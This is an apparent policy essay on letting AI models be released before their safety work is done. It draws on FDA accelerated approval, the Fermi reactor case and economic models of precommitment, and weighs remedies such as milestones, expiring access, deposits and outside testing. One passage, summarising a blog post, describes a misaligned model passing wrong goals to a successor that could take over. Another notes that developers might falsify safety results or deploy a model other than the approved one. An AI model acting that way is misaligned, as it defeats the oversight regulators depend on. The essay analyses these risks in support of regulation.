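It is less clear whether trials now finish sooner. Most conversions take about three years, so trials of drugs approved under the new rules are only starting to produce results. Withdrawals had also begun to speed up before the reform, so any further improvement would not necessarily be due to the new law. AACR's summary reports that the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years for cancer drugs approved between 2013 and 2017, and half of the withdrawals the inspector general counted in 2022 had happened since January 2021.

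The stricter rules could also discourage use of the programme. In 2026 researchers who examined 385 cancer drug approvals from 2006 to 2025 worried that the FDA was using accelerated approval too little, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*. This does not show that the reform was the cause. But if the FDA gave regular approval to drugs with similarly early evidence, their makers would not have to run the confirmatory trial that accelerated approval requires.

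Makena would have passed the new test, because its trial was enrolling patients 15 months before the approval. The enrolment targets and six-monthly reports would probably have helped more, because they could have shown within a year or two that American women were not joining, while the FDA still had time to insist on a different plan.

### The Fermi reactor

Under accelerated approval, patients take a drug while its maker gathers the missing evidence. The Fermi reactor's builders also deferred evidence, but this was safer because nobody could run the reactor yet. In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build the reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. It was a fast breeder, a fairly new type that would make about 1.2 times as much nuclear fuel as it used.

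The regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission, issued a provisional construction permit that August, although its own safety advisers had been noncommittal about the design. Three labour unions challenged the permit, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1960 that the Commission had to make a definitive safety finding before construction. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 1961, with two justices dissenting.

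The case turned on a regulation that required a different finding at each stage:

- *Before construction*, the Commission needed enough information for reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run at the site without undue risk. The company had to list what information was missing, explain why, and say roughly when it would supply it.
- *Before operation*, the Commission needed reasonable assurance that the final design would not endanger public health and safety.

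Justice William Brennan's majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961) accepted that the safety finding needed to build a reactor could be less certain than the one needed to operate it. The law set out separate steps for building and operating, and reactor technology was changing quickly, so engineers might solve some problems during construction. The Commission had used the same procedure for all nine of its provisional permits for developmental power reactors, and the responsible committee in Congress had heard about it repeatedly without asking for a change. Industry witnesses had complained to Congress that a company could build a reactor and then be refused a licence. Congress left that risk in the law, and the majority took this as a sign that a permit was not meant to guarantee a licence.

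The unions feared that the Commission would find it hard to refuse a licence once the company had spent an enormous sum. Brennan answered that the law did not allow the Commission to consider that money, and that the company was building at its own risk. The company would also have to file a full report on hazards, the safety advisers would have to report publicly, and the unions could contest the licence at a hearing and in court. Even a licensed reactor would reach full power only in steps, with a public hearing at each one. The Court would not assume that the Commission would exceed its powers or that these safeguards would fail.

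Justice William Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, thought the law required the safety finding before construction. The Commission had admitted that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant radioactive material. It expected research to settle the question before the reactor started. Douglas wrote that by then, with millions invested, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". The company would want to recover its money, he argued, and "[n]o agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same worry in 1954, when he proposed requiring the full licensing procedure before construction. He withdrew the amendment after the bill's manager assured him that a permit and a licence were equivalent. Brennan thought that exchange was about hearings and notice, while Douglas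 thought it settled the timing of the safety finding.

Brennan's answer to the worry about momentum is weaker than his reading of the law. Forbidding officials to consider the investment does not stop it from influencing them, and a court would struggle to detect that influence in a decision written entirely in terms of safety. But Douglas predicted that regulators would give in but cited no example of one that had. The FDA withdrew Makena after its makers had earned over a billion dollars from it, so regulators can resist such pressure, though in that case it took years.

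The Commission licensed the Fermi reactor to operate. On 5 October 1966, while operators were raising its power, a loose metal plate blocked the flow of the liquid sodium that cooled the core, and two fuel assemblies partly melted. Nobody was hurt, and no dangerous amount of radioactivity escaped.

The accident does not show that Douglas was right. By 1966 the Commission had made the definitive finding that the unions had wanted earlier, but that finding did not prevent the blockage. A finding in 1956 would have rested on even less information, because the final design did not yet exist. To blame the deferral for the accident, one would need evidence beyond the melted fuel that the Commission overlooked a hazard because the reactor was already built.

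### Promises kept and promises delayed

Tibau and colleagues compared fast and slow conversions among the 102 accelerated cancer approvals that the FDA eventually converted to regular approval. The table gives the median number of years conversion took.

| Known when the FDA granted accelerated approval | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| The confirmatory trial was already running | 2.78 | 5.59 |
| The FDA had given the drug priority review | 2.90 | 5.11 |
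| The drug carried the FDA's most serious type of safety warning | 4.61 | 2.90 |
| A standard scale rated the benefit shown so far as low | 3.81 | 2.37 |

An early start had the largest association with speed, but it may not account for the whole difference, because a company confident in its drug has more reason to begin the trial early. Drugs that went on to extend survival also converted faster, with a median of 2.15 years versus 3.70 for the rest. Small benefits take longer to measure, and a company that suspects its drug is weak has little incentive to hurry. Tibau and colleagues therefore advise doctors and patients to treat a delayed trial as a warning about the drug. A regulator could treat a missed deadline for an AI safeguard the same way.

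The companies also had different incentives. The Fermi reactor's owner could not run it until the Commission made the second finding, so each month of delay cost the company money. Makena was on sale for most of its trial, so a quick negative result would have put its maker's income at risk. One reactor is too little evidence for a general rule, and holding back revenue may simply move the pressure onto the regulator, as Douglas feared, but it does give the company a reason to finish the safety work.

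Release can also make the promised work harder, as it probably did with Makena. This is less of a problem for testing a hosted AI model's safeguards, which outsiders can attack as easily after launch as before. It would matter more for studying a model's effects on people, because researchers need a comparison group that has not used the model.

The two schemes also differed in what happened after a missed deadline. An accelerated approval continues until someone withdraws it, so if a trial is late, the drug stays on sale while the FDA prepares its case for withdrawal. The Atomic Energy Act required each construction permit to state a latest completion date. If the company missed that date, the permit expired unless the company could show the Commission a good reason for an extension.

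## The case for agreeing changes in advance and the case against

The makers of Makena and the builders of the Fermi reactor both got permission to go ahead before anyone had answered the main question about their product. This works only if the answer arrives in time and somebody can still act on it. Supporters of agreeing changes in advance can point out that a product becomes expensive to change once others depend on it, while opponents can point out that a regulator can demand little once it has given permission.

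### The argument from lock-in

The case for agreeing changes before release has three premises:

1. At release, neither the developer nor the regulator knows all the harm a model can do.
2. The more people depend on the model, the more it costs to change.
3. An agreement made before release lowers that cost.

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, called the conflict between knowledge and dependence the "dilemma of control". Early on, people can still steer a technology but don't know what harm it will do. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". They complain that many people cite the dilemma without engaging with the rest of his work, which proposed ways around it. He advised keeping several technical options open and preferring technologies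 in which people can find mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply.

The premise about knowledge is only partly true. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, compared the dilemma with about forty years of experience and found that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. For example, a new engine emits pollutants that scientists already understand. Similarly, a developer doesn't need to release a model to learn that working exploits are dangerous, and it can test in advance whether the model writes them. But Parson also lists AI among the loosely defined technologies whose risks depend heavily on how people use them. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is one such risk, and early tests are much less likely to reveal it.

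Parson's cases also cast doubt on the premise about dependence. Governments made car makers clean up exhaust even though millions of dirty cars were already on the road. As an activity grows, its harm becomes harder to deny and the technical remedies improve, so people who want controls often win after losing the first round or two. OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o despite its users' attachment to it. Parson adds that late control counts as success only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. The damage from a flattering chatbot may meet that condition, but a successful attack on a power grid could do permanent damage before anyone could respond.

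The most obvious objection to an early agreement is that nobody can list changes they can't foresee needing. The two sides can still agree on who decides, how fast, and what customers will use in the meantime. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can set different responses to different events. A developer might agree to limit a function to vetted customers within a day if testers find a universal jailbreak, and to retrain its classifier within two weeks if they find a narrow one. When a jailbreak appears, the two sides then only have to establish which kind it is.

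An agreement can also lock in a bad safeguard. Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* points out that governments rarely remove regulations once they have adopted them. Parson argues that controls adopted in ignorance must be easy to loosen as well as tighten. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that specific rules are easier to enforce but soon become outdated and encourage box-ticking, while broad principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. It recommends starting mostly with principles under close supervision and adding rules as knowledge improves. This supports fixing a revision window's deadlines and reporting duties from the start and reviewing its technical tests more often.

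### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Economists can put a value on flexibility. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify restricting an activity. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that could become farmland, where leaving the forest standing keeps both choices open because clearing it is permanent.

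Suppose the owner leaves the forest alone for now. If it later proves very valuable, preserving it will have yielded 320 in total, and clearing it at that point would yield 140. If it proves less valuable, preserving it yields 60 and clearing it still yields 140. With equal chances of each, an owner who must commit today to preserving the forest for ever can expect 190, the average of 320 and 60. An owner who can wait, learn and then choose can expect 230, the average of 320 and 140. The option to decide later is therefore worth 40. In general:

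option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

A and B are the payoffs from the two choices, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The option value is never negative, because a person who chooses after learning the facts can always make the choice they would have made without them.

Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the option has value only if the owner learns in the meantime and can still act on what they learn. Releasing a hosted model can meet both conditions, because the developer can study how people use it and can take it back. In this respect it resembles leaving the forest standing, while publishing the weights resembles clearing it. But a hosted release loses its option value if nobody monitors the model, or if so many hospitals come to rely on it that nobody is willing to withdraw it.

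The same reasoning can support withholding the model, since that also leaves every choice open. The better option depends on whether people would learn more from releasing the model or withholding it, and on what they would lose by waiting. The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy, where postponing action avoids unrecoverable costs but allows irreversible warming. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments should avoid overregulating AI for now while building the capacity to regulate it competently later. This matters for any revision window, because a government without that capacity can't make much use of the extra time.

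### The argument from unfinished work

The case against agreeing changes in advance is that the regulator has a stronger bargaining position before authorisation. A regulator with a veto can block all sales until the safety work is complete. If it accepts a promise instead, the work is left until the developer already has customers and income. The regulator must then notice that the work is late, prove it, and impose a penalty that may also hurt those customers. If enforcement after release is weaker, developers will finish less of the work, so the regulator should insist on it beforehand.

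*An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains why the veto matters so much in drug regulation. The regulator usually demands more evidence than a company would want for itself, and the company runs the extra tests because it cannot sell the drug without them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a similar "release gate" for frontier models, where an unsatisfied regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further fine-tuning before it allowed deployment.

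The idea that a promise can stop being worth keeping comes from economics. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even a well-meaning government may abandon the best plan when the time comes to carry it out. In one example, it would be better if nobody built houses on a flood plain, so the government could announce that it would never pay for dams and levees there. But once the houses existed, protecting them would be the better choice. People foresee this and build, and the government then pays for the levees.

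A regulator could be in the same position. Suppose it lets a developer release a model if the developer promises a better classifier within three months, and warns that it will withdraw the model if the classifier is late. By the deadline, hospitals are using the model, and withdrawing it would disrupt their work. The developer can predict that the regulator will hesitate, so it has less reason to hurry.

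Kydland and Prescott expressed this as a difference between two calculations. A small change in a later policy affects what happens later, and it also affects what people do beforehand because they expect it. At the best choice, the effects taken into account add up to zero:

- *Planning in advance*: later effect + effect on earlier decisions = 0
- *Deciding when the time comes*: later effect = 0

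The second calculation excludes the effect on earlier decisions because people have already made those decisions. The threat of withdrawal was useful to the regulator because it might make the developer work faster. Once the developer has missed the deadline, the threat can no longer have that effect, and only the disadvantages of withdrawal remain.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) says that the problem arises even if the government wants exactly what its citizens want and nothing unexpected happens. AI developers face an additional temptation to abandon their promises, because a stricter classifier may drive customers away. The theory also suggests a solution, designing institutions that make promises hard to abandon. The Academy traces the central bank reforms of the 1990s to this research and considers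 them an important reason for the low inflation that followed.

There are several good replies to the argument from unfinished work. One is that it assumes a veto, which the US executive order of June 2026 doesn't provide. Where release is voluntary, an enforceable promise may give the government more power than it would have without one. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, opposes creating a veto but accepts that the cybersecurity concerns are legitimate. The Cato Institute complained in July 2026 that nobody knew what had made Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. A veto does little for safety if the developer can't tell what work would satisfy the regulator. But publishing the standard would fix that and also make promises easier to enforce.

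Carpenter and Ezell add that a drug company needs the regulator's approval again for its next product. New drugs usually earn more than old ones, so even a profitable company has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. This incentive could be stronger in AI, where new models can follow each other quickly. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra two months after GPT-5.6. But the incentive works only if the regulator is prepared to delay a new model because the developer broke a promise about an earlier one, and users would press the regulator to allow the release if the new model were better and safer.

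Later enforcement is sometimes effective. The Commerce Department got Fable 5 taken offline three days after its release, before many customers could have come to depend on it. Some safety work also has to wait until after release because it involves studying how the public uses a model. The regulator loses nothing by deferring that work, since it could not have been done before release. The argument against deferring safety work is much stronger when a developer could finish a classifier in three months and asks to sell the model in the meantime.

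### How reliable a promise has to be

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on whether the developer keeps its word. Benefits and harms are to society as a whole, in arbitrary units. Releasing a hosted model now instead of in three months gains 30, but the model does expected harm of 5 a month until the developer finishes a missing safeguard. The work takes three months if the developer keeps its promise and 24 months if it doesn't. If the developer waits, it finishes the safeguard before release and avoids this harm.

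The extra harm from early release is therefore 15 if the developer keeps the promise and 120 if it doesn't. If *k* is the chance that it keeps the promise:

expected extra harm = 15*k* + 120(1 − *k*) = 15 + 105(1 − *k*)

Compared with waiting, early release leaves society 15 better off if the developer keeps its promise and 90 worse off if it doesn't. Early release is therefore better than waiting only if *k*, the probability that the developer keeps its promise, is above 6/7 (about 86%), or more than six promises kept for every one broken.

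That is a demanding standard, given that trials were overdue for about a third of the accelerated drug approvals still awaiting results in 2022. But keeping a promise late does less harm than abandoning it. In the example, early release is still better than waiting if the safeguard arrives in the fifth month, because the harm by then is only 25.

The result is also sensitive to the monthly harm. At 1 a month, early release is always worthwhile, because the total harm is only 24 even if the promise is broken. At 10 a month, the total is 30 even if the promise is kept, so early release is never worthwhile. The monthly harm is one of the numbers people know least about at release, and a developer that is unsure whether it is closer to 1 or 10 can't justify early release just by being trustworthy.

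How a model is released can matter more than a promise to change it later. In the table, "published weights" assumes that nobody replaces their copy with the safer version and that people use the old one for 24 months. "Vetted users" assumes that restricting access keeps a third of the gain and a tenth of the harm.

| Form of release | Gain | Harm if promise kept | Harm if promise broken | Chance of keeping it must exceed |
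|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, open to everyone | 30 | 15 | 120 | 86% |
| Published weights | 30 | 120 | 120 | early release never pays |
| Hosted, vetted users only | 10 | 1.5 | 12 | 19% |

Once a developer has published a model's weights, keeping a promise to add safeguards later does not change the copies already in use. If half the harm stopped after three months because some people switched to the safer version, the total harm would still be 67.5, more than twice the gain. Waiting to publish helps only if the safeguard is part of the weights and hard to remove, since a download does not include the developer's classifiers.

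Even an unreliable promise is acceptable if limiting access reduces harm much more than it reduces benefits. That is plausible for a cybersecurity model that only vetted defenders can use. If limiting access cut both harm and benefits by nine-tenths, the required chance of the promise being kept would go back up to 86%.

### Whether waiting is safe

A company can use a model internally before releasing it to the public, so waiting can carry risks that the example leaves out. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommended that developers disclose how they manage the risks of internal use and give whistleblowers much stronger protection.

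AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from mid-2026, goes further, arguing that delaying release can make people less safe. If a company uses a misaligned model to develop its successor, the successor may inherit the wrong goals. If the successor is capable enough to take over, a safety check just before its release will probably come too late. A longer delay also widens the gap between the models the company has and the models everyone else knows about. The public and governments then have less time to adapt, power becomes more concentrated, and outside researchers don't have the best models for safety work. The post tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

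On this view, Anthropic should have released Claude Mythos soon after training it. The post also argues against the government's restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and suggests that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 may do harm by adding requirements mainly at release. It argues that trusted access is probably not a good substitute for a public release, because giving a model to a few partners loses most of the benefits.

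The post concedes several points in favour of release rules. Delaying the public release of the first models that could help cause a catastrophe would probably reduce misuse in the short term. Public release also lets rivals use a model to speed up their own AI research, which may be its greatest drawback. And a delay might be a first step towards limits on internal use. The author is "far from confident" that release rules do more harm than good.

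This objection is convincing against safety rules that apply only at release. It is weaker as a reason to release a model without its safeguards, because the developer could restrict internal use while it finished them. If early release brought safety benefits worth another 10 in the example, the gain would be 40, and the promise would need a 76% chance of being kept instead of 86%. But if the developer suspended risky internal work during the three months, much of that extra 10 would disappear, because the gap between its own models and public ones would grow more slowly.

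### Testing the remedies

A remedy can make the developer more likely to keep its promise or limit the damage if it doesn't. Milestones and expiring access are the most promising because the developer automatically loses something when the work is late, whereas the other remedies depend more on somebody deciding to act.

Suppose access to the hosted model in the example ends after six months unless the developer has finished the safeguard. A broken promise then causes harm of 30 instead of 120. If ending access causes customers another 20 in harm, the total is 50, and early release is worthwhile as long as the chance that the developer keeps its promise is above 57%.

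The threat of withdrawal has to be believable. After six months, keeping the model on sale for the remaining 18 would cause further harm of 90. If customers have become so dependent on it that withdrawal would cause harm of 100, an official who weighs only future harm will extend the deadline. The developer can foresee this, just as people in the flood plain could. An expiry date therefore works best when it comes early and customers have another model to switch to. The agreement should also state what would justify an extension, as the law did for the Fermi reactor's construction permit. Expiry dates don't help with published weights, which can't be withdrawn.

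With milestones, the regulator doesn't need to withdraw access it has already allowed. The developer could start with vetted users and open the model to everyone only after finishing the safeguard. With the numbers above, this gains 8.5 if the work is on time, compared with 15 for a full release followed by a kept promise. But a broken promise does far less harm, and the regulator can still withhold full release. If the work is late, the public goes without the model for longer, and the regulator will come under pressure to relax the milestone. Milestones also can't secure any work due after the last one, when the developer already has full access to the market.

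A deposit that the developer forfeits if it misses the deadline is easier to collect than a fine, because the regulator already has the money. The deposit has to be larger when broken promises are less likely to be caught. If abandoning the work would save the developer $40 million and the regulator would detect and prove only half of all broken promises, the deposit must exceed $80 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be far too small in that case. Even a large deposit leaves the unsafe model on sale, and a rich company may treat the deposit as a fee for launching early. A smaller competitor might not be able to raise the money.

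Outside checks make the other remedies work better. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug regulators can easily see that a company is testing its product. A frontier developer can run tests on its own computers without outsiders knowing. *Certified Safe* warns that a developer might falsify its results, leave out required safeguards or deploy a different model from the one regulators approved. An inspector could reduce these risks by testing the live model every month with attacks the developer hasn't seen. If this raised the chance of catching a broken promise from 50% to 90%, the necessary deposit would fall from $80 million to about $44 million. But a check has no effect on a developer that can ignore the result, as Anthropic was free to do after METR's critical review.

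Publishing every change is the easiest remedy, but the weakest by itself. It would help when companies quietly rewrite their promises. In Zhu's sample, companies' own summaries did not fully disclose 64% of material changes to safety frameworks. A public list would let customers and regulators object to a weakened commitment before its deadline. The list should also include open promises and their due dates, because a safeguard the developer never builds would not appear in a list of changes.
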